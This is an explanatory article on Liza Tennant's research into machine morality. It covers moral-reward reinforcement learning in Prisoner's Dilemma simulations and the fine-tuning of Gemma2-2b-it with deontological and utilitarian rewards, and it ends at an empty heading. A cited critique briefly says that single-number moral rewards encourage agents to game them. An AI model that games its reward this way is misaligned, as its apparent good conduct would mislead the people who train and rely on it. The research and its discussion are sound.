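# Elizaveta (Liza) Tennant and her research on machine morality

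## Education, career and the question behind the doctorate

Elizaveta Tennant, who also publishes as Liza Tennant, is an artificial intelligence researcher at University College London (UCL) who came to the field from psychology and linguistics. She works on machine morality, the study of how to give artificial systems moral behaviour. In her doctoral research, with the computer scientists Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, she turns a moral principle into a formula, uses the formula to reward a program as it learns, and examines how the program then behaves. The programs were at first simple simulated players of two-person games, and a 2025 conference paper used a small language model. She and her co-authors also argue for a "hybrid" approach, which combines explicitly stated moral principles with learning.

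### Education and early work

On her homepage, Tennant lists a BSc in Psychology and Language Sciences at UCL (2016-2019) and an MPhil (a research master's degree) in psychology at the University of Cambridge (2019-2020). At Cambridge she did full-time research in the Political Psychology Lab. She studied political and linguistic behaviour on Twitter using social network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom, and natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer. She published her earlier papers under the surname Karmannaya, which she says she has been changing to Tennant.

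Two papers predate the doctorate, and the first came out while Tennant was an undergraduate. For *Monotasking or multitasking*, Lascău, Gould and colleagues (2019) surveyed 317 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about how they manage their work and time. Tennant contributed quantitative analysis of the responses. Many of the workers scored high on a measure of polychronicity, a preference for switching often between tasks. That preference suits the platform, where tasks appear at irregular intervals and are taken quickly, but multitasking also tends to lower productivity, which the people who post the tasks want to keep high.

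The second, *The Grammar of Politics*, is a 2021 preprint with L. de-Wit that grew out of her interest in political language. In the annotated *Publications* list on her site, Tennant describes it as testing a hypothesis about how political conservatives use nouns, first on language and network data from Twitter and then against two survey studies. Neither paper is about machine ethics.

Between Cambridge and the doctorate, she worked in industry. In 2020 she was a behavioural and AI scientist at ProdX.ai, a startup building automated coaching to make digital workers more productive. In 2021 she moved to Rooster Insurance, a car insurance startup that based its prices on behavioural data instead of demographics. From 2021 to 2022 she was a quantitative user-experience researcher in the markets business of JPMorgan's investment bank.

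### The doctorate and Google DeepMind

Tennant began her PhD in computer science at UCL in 2022, in the Machine Intelligence Lab. The Leverhulme Doctoral Training Programme for the Ecological Study of the Brain funds her PhD. The programme trains students to study how brain function, behaviour and real-world environments interact. Its supervisors come from seven disciplines, including architecture, neuroscience and computer science, according to *Leverhulme Doctoral Training Programme for the Ecological Study of the Brain (Research)*, a course listing by UCAS, the British university admissions service.

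Tennant wrote all the main papers of her doctorate with Hailes and Musolesi. The first, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), was on simulated agents that learn from moral rewards, and a 2024 paper extended those simulations to mixed populations. A manifesto for the hybrid approach first appeared as a preprint in December 2023. The three moved on to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025) and also wrote a workshop paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025). On the language-model paper, Tennant and Musolesi both have a second affiliation, at the University of Bologna. The paper's acknowledgements list the Leverhulme Trust and MENTOR, an Italian ministry project on controlling multi-agent systems for search and rescue after natural disasters.

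Tennant's move from political psychology to machine ethics is only partly documented. She has not publicly named a turning point, but *Talks and presentations*, a dated list on her site, shows the change of subject. In February 2020 she spoke at Darwin College, Cambridge, about social psychology, politics and Twitter. By November 2023 she was telling student societies at the London School of Economics what social scientists could bring to research on moral alignment, using her own simulations as the example. In April 2024 she presented her work on moral agents to a journal club in UCL's psychology and language department, where she had taken her first degree. On 15 January 2025 she returned to the Political Psychology Lab at Cambridge to give an hour-long talk on moral alignment for AI agents. Over the same period she took part in AI safety events, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's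 summer school in July 2023 and the Vienna Alignment Workshop a year later.

Tennant is a doctoral candidate at UCL who joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a Student Researcher in 2025 and still works there on morally aligned AI, according to the biography published in February 2026 with her invited talk *Between Rules and Reasoning*. This biography is the best source for her present role. She gave the talk in Singapore on 26 January 2026 at a machine ethics workshop of the AAAI conference, a large AI meeting. According to the biography, she moved during the PhD to "ML-first techniques", which put machine learning at the centre of her method, but she still draws on the human sciences and humanities to formalise ethics. Her website feed listed the same two roles on 18 March 2026, the latest dated statement of her position. No completed thesis, later job or paper from her time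 at DeepMind appears to be public.

### Why moral alignment

Tennant explains why she chose the topic in *Liza Tennant*, an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. She writes that many researchers are improving AI models' performance on particular tasks, but she regards social and moral reasoning as a more fundamental part of intelligence. She wants models to have it before they are deployed, so that they do not harm society as a side effect of performing their tasks. She also expects finished systems to become harder to interpret and harder to correct through further training, so she argues for building morality into the core of a system early. This argument fits her simulations, whose agents learn from moral rewards from the start, better than it fits her language-model paper, in which the moral reward is introduced after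 the developer has already trained the model.

Moral alignment here means making an AI system's choices conform to moral values, which is different from making the system good at its task. A system can achieve one without the other. Tennant and colleagues give the example of lending in slides for their 2025 conference paper. People may want a lending system to be accurate and also want its decisions not to depend on an applicant's race or gender. Accuracy is relatively easy to measure, because a loan is eventually either repaid or not. People disagree about moral values, and there is no comparable set of correct answers for a system to learn from.

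The usual way round this problem is to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank a language model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which outputs people prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Tennant and colleagues object that rankings are expensive to collect, that the raters may not represent the wider public, and that human preferences are inconsistent. Their main objection is that nobody writes the values down at any stage, so nobody can inspect them, and a model that appears to hold good values may only be imitating the morality of its users.

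Her doctorate explores the alternative of writing the value down first, as a formula, and letting the system learn from it. Anyone who can read the formula can see what the designer intended and argue with it. Tennant and her co-authors acknowledge that someone has to specify a reward for each environment, whereas RLHF can use text about any subject. A formula can also be transparent and still express the principle behind it poorly, so the approach depends heavily on how well a short expression can capture something like fairness or duty.

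### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by letting it try actions and giving it numerical rewards, so that it becomes more likely to choose actions that earn more. The agent is not shown correct answers, so the designer has to express everything it should learn through the reward.

In Tennant's games, the agent observes a state, typically each player's last move. It then picks an action and receives a reward. Over many rounds it settles on a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state.

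An agent's reward can come from the game or from a moral principle. The game reward, also called the extrinsic reward, is the points the agent earns in the game. An intrinsic moral reward is calculated with a formula that the designer bases on a moral principle, and it can replace the game reward or work alongside it. The agent develops the policy but not the formula, so "intrinsic" does not mean that the agent develops a conscience.

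The same scheme works for a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM used to choose actions in an environment. In the 2025 paper, a written prompt describes the game and the model replies with a label for one of the moves. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model to change its behaviour. Like RLHF, Tennant's method fine-tunes a model with reinforcement learning, but it bases the reward on a stated moral formula instead of inferring it from people's rankings.

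### The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The most important one in Tennant's work is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), a repeated two-player game in which each player cooperates or defects every round. Tennant and colleagues use the points below, with the row player's score first in each cell.

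| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player who cares only about points does better by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. The opponent faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when both could have had 3. In their slides, Tennant and colleagues call the two motives for defecting greed, the pull of the extra point from exploiting a cooperator, and fear of being exploited.

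When the game is repeated, an opponent can retaliate. A strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, while one who always defects earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Defecting only in the tenth round would earn 31, since no punishment can follow. So a selfish player who looks ahead has good reason to cooperate with an opponent like this one rather than always defect.

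Players can still get stuck in mutual defection. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who switches to cooperation scores 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later, so neither side benefits from changing alone. Tennant and colleagues think learning agents in such situations are most likely to settle on mutual defection. They observe that people often cooperate anyway, and say moral values and norms play a key role in this. The game is therefore well suited to testing moral rewards, because an agent that learns from points alone will probably end up defecting, and a researcher can see whether a different reward changes that.

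The game is also very limited, with two possible actions, payoffs that everyone knows and no third party who could be hurt. The authors admit that it is simplistic, but argue that many everyday situations share its mix of common and conflicting interests, and researchers have long used it to study learning agents.

### Two principles as rewards

Deontology judges an action by whether it conforms to a duty or norm. Tennant and her co-authors trace this tradition to Immanuel Kant and take from it the norm that one should not defect against a cooperator. Their deontological reward is a penalty for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round.

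Utilitarianism judges an action by what it does for the welfare of everyone affected. Tennant and her co-authors base their utilitarian reward on Jeremy Bentham's philosophy and define it as the sum of both players' points in a round.

The utilitarian reward reverses the selfish reasoning. With the payoffs in the table, mutual cooperation is worth 6, a round in which only one player defects is worth 4, and mutual defection is worth 2, so cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does. An agent that maximises this total will therefore keep cooperating with someone who exploits it in every round, because a split of 0 and 4 still adds up to more than 1 and 1.

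The deontological reward determines much less of the agent's behavior. If the opponent cooperated last time, only defecting brings a penalty. If the opponent defected last time, both moves earn zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent that forgives every defection follows the norm as well as one that always retaliates, so a designer cannot predict from the formula alone which of them training will produce.

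## Simulations of agents that learn from moral rewards

Tennant's first doctoral paper appeared in 2023 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. It pairs simulated agents that learn from different rewards and records how they treat each other. Her 2024 paper puts similar agents into groups of 16 and lets them choose their partners.

### Three games and six kinds of agent

For *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used the IPD and two related games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, both players do worst if neither volunteers, but each would rather that the other did it. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who doubts that the other will turn up can settle for a hare. Greed motivates defection in the Volunteer's Dilemma, fear motivates it in the Stag Hunt, and both motivate it in the IPD.

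| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 each | cooperator 1, defector 4 | 2 each |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 4 each | cooperator 2, defector 5 | 1 each |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5 each | cooperator 1, defector 4 | 2 each |

The two lowest IPD scores are one point higher here than in the version Tennant used later, but defecting still earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the opponent does.

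An agent saw only the two moves from the previous round. That makes four possible states with two actions in each, so everything an agent learned fits into eight numbers. These are Q-values, estimates of the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. The algorithm, tabular Q-learning, adjusts one of them after every round:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

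Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value available in that state. The learning rate α was 0.01, which keeps each change small. The discount factor γ was 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. Agents started by moving at random and gradually shifted to whichever move had the higher Q-value. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing 100 times in each game.

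All the agents learned this way and differed only in their rewards. Besides the selfish, utilitarian and deontological agents, there were three based on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges character rather than single acts or their results.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| **Selfish** | its own points |
| **Utilitarian** | its own points plus the opponent's |
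| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| **Virtue-equality** | 1 minus (the gap between the two scores divided by their sum) |
| **Virtue-kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| **Virtue-mixed** | half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

These formulas capture little of Aristotle's ethics. The kindness reward does not depend on what the opponent does. The equality reward is 1 whenever the players' scores match, so mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation. If one player exploits the other in the IPD, their scores differ by 3 and sum to 5, so both would receive an equality reward of 0.4.

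### A utilitarian agent against a selfish one

Suppose a utilitarian agent faces a selfish agent that already defects every time. If the utilitarian agent cooperates, it gets 1 point and its opponent gets 4, so its reward is 5. If it defects, both get 2 and its reward is 4. Starting from Q-values of zero, the first cooperative move raises the Q-value for cooperating by 0.01 × 5, or 0.05, and the first defection raises the Q-value for defecting by 0.04.

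Cooperating also has the higher long-run value. Cooperating forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50, while defecting once and then cooperating forever is worth 4 + 0.9 × 50, or 49. The selfish agent gets 4 points for defecting against a cooperator and would get 3 for cooperating. Neither agent has a reason to change, so the selfish agent scores 4 and its opponent scores 1 in every round.

By the last round of the IPD in all 100 runs, selfish agents defected against every type, while the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with everyone. These four types therefore cooperated with each other, but the selfish agent exploited them. The equality part of the mixed agent's reward did not protect it, because cooperating with a defector earned it 0.7 (half of 0.4, plus 0.5) and defecting earned it only 0.5. In further tests, the mixed agent escaped exploitation only when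 equality had more than 80% of the weight, and by then it behaved like a pure equality agent.

The equality agent defended itself against the selfish agent, and the two ended in mutual defection on every run. But two equality agents also ended in mutual defection half the time, and an equality agent exploited the more cooperative types on 15-20% of runs, even though cooperating with them would have earned it more. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to too little training, and report that after 50,000 rounds the equality agent cooperated fully on every run. This makes sense against cooperators, but the formula still favours defecting against a constant defector, so it is hard to see why the result would hold against a selfish opponent.

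After an opponent defects, the deontological reward is zero for either move, so it doesn't determine the agent's choice. The agent always cooperated with the selfish learner, but it defected in half the runs against a fixed program that always defects.

Exploitation was less common in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited the four cooperative types on 56-57% of runs and reached mutual cooperation with them on more than 40%. In the Stag Hunt, it exploited them on at most 43% of runs and reached mutual cooperation on more than 55%. How often a selfish agent exploits a moral one therefore depends heavily on the game's payoffs.

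The researchers also compared the pairs' total points, the equality of their scores and the lower of the two scores. Any combination of the four cooperative types did best on all three measures. The equality agent produced less equal results than agents whose rewards aren't based on equality, again because its training was too short.

### How much depends on the learning algorithm

With this game's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a selfish player earns a discounted total of 30 by always cooperating with tit for tat, but only 22 by always defecting. Yet the selfish agent learned to defect against tit for tat on every run. Since this was the worse strategy even for a selfish player, the agent's constant defection in these experiments is partly a result of the algorithm and the length of training.

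The results also depend on how much the agents explore at random. When the researchers held exploration at 5% throughout, pairs of utilitarian agents got stuck early and ended in each of the four possible outcomes on about a quarter of runs. Pairs of deontological or kindness agents still cooperated. They have less to learn because their rewards depend only on their own move and, for the deontological agent, a previous move it can already see. This is a practical advantage of rewarding conduct rather than results, at least for simple learners.

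### Letting agents choose their partners

In the pair experiments, agents could not leave a partner that exploited them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) added partner selection in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. Each run had 16 agents and lasted 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the latest move of each of the other 15, chose one of them as a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. During the game, each player saw only the other's last move.

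Fifteen moves can combine in 32,768 ways, too many for a small table, so the agents used neural networks to estimate the Q-values. Each agent had one network for choosing partners and another for playing, both trained on the same reward. Agents could not see one another's types, but the list of moves kept a fixed order, so an agent could learn which positions tended to hold defectors.

When agents can choose their partners, a selfish agent attracts partners by cooperating but earns more from each of them by defecting. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had found that partner selection could lead even purely selfish learners to cooperate. Tennant and her co-authors wanted to know what happens when agents have different morals and may not all prefer cooperative partners.

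They kept the selfish agent and four prosocial types (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness) and added an antisocial counterpart for each:

- The anti-utilitarian agent's reward is the negative of the two players' total.
- The malicious deontological agent earns 5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round.
- The inequality agent earns more as the gap between the scores grows relative to their sum.
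- The aggression agent earns 5 for any defection.

Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type. The researchers ran each population 20 times. They tracked cooperation, the same three outcomes as before, how often agents chose each type, and how much game reward and moral reward each type earned.

### Which types helped and which did harm

Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority. It was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority, because those agents are rewarded for lowering the total payoff, which is smallest when both players defect.

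Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in every population. A utilitarian majority had some effect at first, but selfish cooperation there fell to 10% in the second half of training. Selfish agents cooperated most, almost 40% of the time, in the population with an equality majority. The equality agents in that population also cooperated about 40% of the time, and Tennant and colleagues conclude that this drove the selfish agent's behaviour. The matching rates are suggestive, but no experiment isolated the cause. A plausible explanation is that the equality reward favours matching the opponent's move, so defectors risk defection in return. They don't face this risk with utilitarian and kindness agents that have finished learning.

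Despite this influence, the population with an equality majority cooperated less than populations with any other prosocial majority, and its average equality score never rose above 0.7. It reached that score as much through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation.

The deontological majority did more obvious harm. Its members learned to cooperate almost all the time, but cooperation in the population as a whole settled at only 60%. They had learned to choose anti-utilitarian and aggression agents as partners, and these partners exploited them. The deontological agents learned to make this choice because every agent in the simulation made a random move 5% of the time, and an accidental defection brought a deontological agent no penalty if its partner had just defected.

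The exploiters earned especially high game rewards in this population. Deontological agents earned the lowest game reward of any type overall, but their moral reward, the only reward they were trained on, was often high. Tennant and colleagues call the behaviour "self-sabotaging" and attribute it to having defined the agents' norm too narrowly.

The most useful result in the two papers is that partner selection revealed a difference between deontological and kindness agents. In the pair experiments, both kinds of agent had cooperated with every learner, so a designer would have had little reason to prefer one reward to the other. The kindness reward is the same whoever the agent cooperates with, so it gives the agent no reason to look for defectors.

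### Later work on partner selection

Later studies have focused more on partner selection than on moral rewards. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, simulated 32 selfish learners and found that choosing partners fostered mutual cooperation. But when agents could also identify their opponent and saw only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, because defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. When agents could see five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50% again. The information agents have about each other can therefore greatly affect cooperation, and Tennant tested only one such arrangement in her population simulations.

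In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell and Leung (2026) used mathematical analysis instead of simulation. They proved that partner selection promotes cooperation under simple selection rules, and that cooperation can emerge only if the population has some variation. Their agents are also self-interested, so neither study tests the moral rewards.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a richer simulation in which agents chose partners differently. Its agents are language models with different moral types, including selfish, kin-focused, reciprocal and "universal", which means caring for everyone. The universal agents invited everybody, and the other types generally preferred reciprocal and universal partners to selfish and kin-focused ones. None of the types sought out exploiters as Tennant's deontological agents did. The set-ups differ too much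 for this to refute her result, but it suggests that her agents' self-sabotage comes from one particular reward and may not be a general hazard of following norms.

### What small games can say about morality

These simulations are good evidence about the effects of rewards because the designer knows the exact formula, can change one term and can watch how a population of learners responds. The simulations can also expose a loophole, as they did with the deontological norm, before anyone uses the same reward in a system that matters.

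These simulations show very little about moral understanding. An agent in the 2023 paper has eight numbers and no concept of a promise, a victim or a duty. "Deontological" is a label for one penalty, and a Kantian would object that avoiding penalties is not the same as acting from duty. The percentages also don't predict how a system would behave where actions are open-ended and harm is hard to measure.

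Tennant and her co-authors concede much of this. They describe the 2023 agents as "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and say they did not test other norms, such as punishing defectors. In the 2024 paper, they call for more complex moral frameworks, rewards that mix moral and selfish aims, and settings where agents see only part of what is happening. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) add that the method relies on clear numerical payoffs, and that some of the rewards also need a fixed set of actions. They leave open how to obtain such a reward for an open-ended task.

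Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that expressing a moral reward as a single number hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to game it. They think of a virtue as a disposition that should persist when an agent's partners or incentives change. Most of Tennant's types cooperated at similar rates across the nine populations, but they learned afresh in each one. Testing for such a disposition would mean training a kindness agent in one population, then moving it to another or changing its reward, and checking whether it stayed kind.

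Results from one game may also not hold in others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language models cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a Public Goods Game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Their behaviour also varied with the moral framing of the task and with whether their survival was at risk. Tennant's 2023 paper covered three games, but the population results all come from the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is unknown whether an equality majority would still influence selfish agents in a Stag Hunt, or whether deontological agents would still seek out defectors.

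## Fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, by Tennant and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model with rewards based on moral formulas. Unlike the simulated agents, which started training with no prior knowledge, a language model has already learned from a great deal of text about cooperation and betrayal, and it can read a description of a game it has never played. The researchers hoped that rewards in one game would change how the model interpreted the choices, so that it would apply the same principle in other games.

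### The training procedure

The model is Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). The researchers chose a small model because many agents will have to run on individual devices using little computing power.

In each round, the model receives a prompt with the payoff table, both players' previous moves and the points they earned. The prompt doesn't mention cooperation, defection or the Prisoner's Dilemma, to keep the model from repeating what it has read about the game. The two moves have neutral names, "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting. The prompt asks which action the model would take "to achieve the highest possible score in points" and tells it not to explain its reasoning.

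The researchers instructed the model to pursue points whichever reward they trained it on. A model trained on a moral reward was therefore learning to give up points despite this instruction. Its cooperation can't be simple obedience to the prompt, but the training also taught it to disregard part of the prompt.

The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method for fine-tuning language models with rewards. PPO adjusts the model in small steps, making a reply more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so that it can still write coherent text.

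Each run had 1,000 episodes. An episode began with a random pair of previous moves, continued for five rounds against tit for tat and ended with a PPO update. In a second set-up, two copies of the model learned while playing each other for three rounds per episode. The researchers also trained models against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, which set a program's random choices, and averaged the results.

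Any reply other than a legal move received a reward of −6. Tennant and colleagues preferred this penalty to a format that allowed only legal moves, because they feared such a format would let a model hide undesirable behaviour. In about one in six of the early runs, the model never produced a legal move, and they left these runs out of the analysis.

### Four rewards for the same move

Suppose the opponent cooperated in the previous round and cooperates again now. The four main rewards score the model's two options as follows.

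| Reward | Formula | Defecting earns | Cooperating earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | the model's own points | 4 | 3 |
| **Deontological** | −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | −3 | 0 |
| **Utilitarian** | both players' points added together | 4 | 6 |
| **Game + deontological** | the model's own points, minus 3 for breaking the norm | 1 | 3 |

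Only the game reward favours defecting here. If the opponent defected last time and defects again, the combined reward gives 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, because the norm no longer applies. Within a single round, the combined reward therefore favours tit for tat, which means copying the opponent's last move.

### What each reward taught

Against tit for tat, the game reward taught the model to defect nearly all the time. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation.

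The deontological reward almost eliminated defection against a cooperator. During training the model also came to cooperate in general, although the reward is the same for either action after the opponent defects. In later tests against an opponent that moved at random, the deontological models mostly defected after the opponent did, possibly because tit for tat rarely defects against a model that cooperates, which gives the model little practice in responding to defection.

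With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and still avoided defecting against a cooperator. This is consistent with the tit-for-tat policy that the formula favours. When two tit-for-tat players start from random previous moves, some pairs keep cooperating, some keep defecting and the rest alternate, so on average they cooperate half the time.

When two models learned together, the game and deontological rewards had similar effects to before, but the utilitarian and combined rewards produced slightly more defection.

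### Constant defection against tit for tat

Tennant and colleagues call the selfish model's constant defection a Nash equilibrium against tit for tat, and repeat the claim in their conference slides (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. With these payoffs, constant defection is the best reply to tit for tat only for a player who cares little about the future.

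Suppose an opponent playing tit for tat is about to cooperate. A player who defects gets 4 points instead of 3. The opponent then defects in the next round, so if the player goes back to cooperating, they get 0 instead of 3. If δ is the weight the player gives to the next round relative to the present one, defecting once benefits the player only if the 1 point gained is greater than 3δ, so δ must be below one third.

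The threshold is the same for permanent strategies. Cooperating forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) and defecting forever is worth 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), so cooperating is worth more whenever δ is above one third. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, which may be the intended claim, but a tit-for-tat player does not always defect.

The model's behaviour makes sense if training counted only the present round. The paper describes a reward for each move and an update after each batch of moves, but no step that credits a move with points earned in later rounds. The result for the combined reward also supports this explanation. The model cooperated half the time, but a player with δ above one third would cooperate with tit for tat even after a defection, to restore mutual cooperation, and would end up cooperating almost always.

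So the "selfish" model was probably short-sighted as well as selfish. A selfish player with some foresight would also have cooperated with tit for tat and behaved much like the utilitarian model. Part of the contrast between the game reward and the moral rewards seems to come from how much weight training gave to future rewards. The utilitarian result doesn't depend on this, because cooperating raises the pair's total in every round. The selfish learner in the 2023 simulations also defected against tit for tat, although its algorithm counted future rewards.

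### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Developers often need to correct a model that already behaves badly. To simulate this, the researchers trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities rather than loses knowledge.

Cooperation rose after the switch to a moral reward but didn't reach the level of models trained on one throughout. The models that switched had half as many episodes of moral training, which may explain the difference. Moral rewards varied widely between runs after the switch to the utilitarian formula.

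The paper's accounts of the later tests are not fully consistent. In one passage, the retrained models play much like those trained only on moral rewards. In another, every model outside the two purely moral conditions cooperates less. The results are therefore good evidence for a partial reversal at most. The researchers had also created the selfish habit, with 500 episodes on the same prompt, and it may have been easier to reverse than one acquired in a model's original training.

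### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on the IPD and four games the models hadn't trained on: the Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Defective Coordination has deliberately odd labels, so both players do best when both "defect". Each trained model played 10 episodes of five rounds per game against an opponent that moved at random. The moves had new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting.

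The researchers measured moral regret, the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the agent received. Zero regret is a perfect score. They calculated regret separately for each principle, so a model trained on one principle could also be judged by the other.

All the models transferred reasonably well by the deontological measure. The deontological models did especially well, with very little regret in any game, and they almost never defected against a cooperator. They mostly defected after a defection, so they were responding to the opponent's last move rather than repeating one action. In Defective Coordination, though, mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1. Defecting there wrongs nobody, so following the norm has no obvious moral value.

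The utilitarian models did worse. They cooperated almost every time, no matter what the opponent had done or what the payoffs were, even where this lowered total welfare. The table gives the two players' combined points for each outcome. The last column, calculated from those payoffs, shows the average total when one player always cooperates and the other moves at random, as a share of the highest possible total.

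| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Share earned by always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| **Defective Coordination** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 13% |

This order is consistent with the reported results. By the utilitarian measure, the models did better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in the other three games, and the utilitarian models did especially poorly in Defective Coordination. In that game, always cooperating earns an average total of 1 point per round, while always defecting earns 4. A fixed habit of cooperating is therefore enough to explain the utilitarian models' pattern, without assuming that they had learned to take total welfare into account.

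Tennant and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Cooperation was always the best choice in the training game, so the model could earn the maximum reward without learning why. They also suggest that it may have been unable to account for the opponent's previous move. The utilitarian models did as well as the deontological ones on the deontological measure, because an agent that always cooperates never breaks the norm.

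### Learning the labels instead of the game

The new action names were meant to show that the models hadn't just memorised the old ones. But "action3" took the place of "action1" in the payoff table and still had the lower number, so a model could pass the test by choosing whichever action came first.

Two further tests suggest that the models relied on cues like these. In one, the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The selfish models kept choosing "action2", which made them appear very moral, while the morally trained models appeared worse. In the other, the researchers used the new names but reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table. The selfish models again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones, because they now chose the action in the row where defection used to be. When the researchers reversed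 only the rows or only the columns, behaviour changed little.

The model followed the names when they were familiar, and could follow the position in the table when they were not. A model that worked out the consequences of its choice from the payoffs would probably not fail in either way.

Rewording the prompt had mixed effects. When it described the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models chose much as before. When it described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no numbers, the models' choices moved closer to random, though the morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation. The models also showed similar patterns of choice when the prompt mentioned a "game" but gave no payoffs. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have been applying a learned value to new situations or simply favouring the lower-numbered action.

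Oh and Demberg (2025) found a similar problem in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", an older model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, reversed almost all its apparent preferences. With the new labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Nobody had trained that model on a game with fixed labels, so Tennant's fine-tuning is probably not the only source of the problem.

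Richer stories may not remove the influence of wording either. *Learning Morality from Games?*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, trained agents with moral rewards on text versions of scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. The agents developed stable preferences, but the wording of the action labels still influenced them, and the preferences carried over only to a limited extent when the same actions were reworded.

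### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a way to test language models for moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The group wants evaluators to vary both relevant details of a question, such as whether a lie protects a surprise party, which may make it acceptable, and irrelevant ones, such as whether the lie is told on a Tuesday.

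By this standard, Tennant's fine-tuned models showed performance without competence. Changing what the action names meant was enough to make selfish models look moral, even though an action's name is morally irrelevant. The utilitarian models also mostly ignored the payoffs, which a utilitarian should consider.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic about what language models know. They used a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written scoring criteria. Three leading models' open-ended answers had scored about 68-72% against these criteria. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own criteria, the models covered 84-89% of the philosophers' points. Four small models covered 81-86%, although their open-ended answers had scored only 54-58%.

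This is a good reason not to judge a model's moral knowledge from one-label replies like those in Tennant's experiments. But listing considerations is a different skill from acting on them. Gemma might be able to explain why exploiting a cooperator is wrong and still choose its move by where it appears in a table. A model with three billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that even very limited models can do well on this measure.

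### Tests in realistic settings and other training methods

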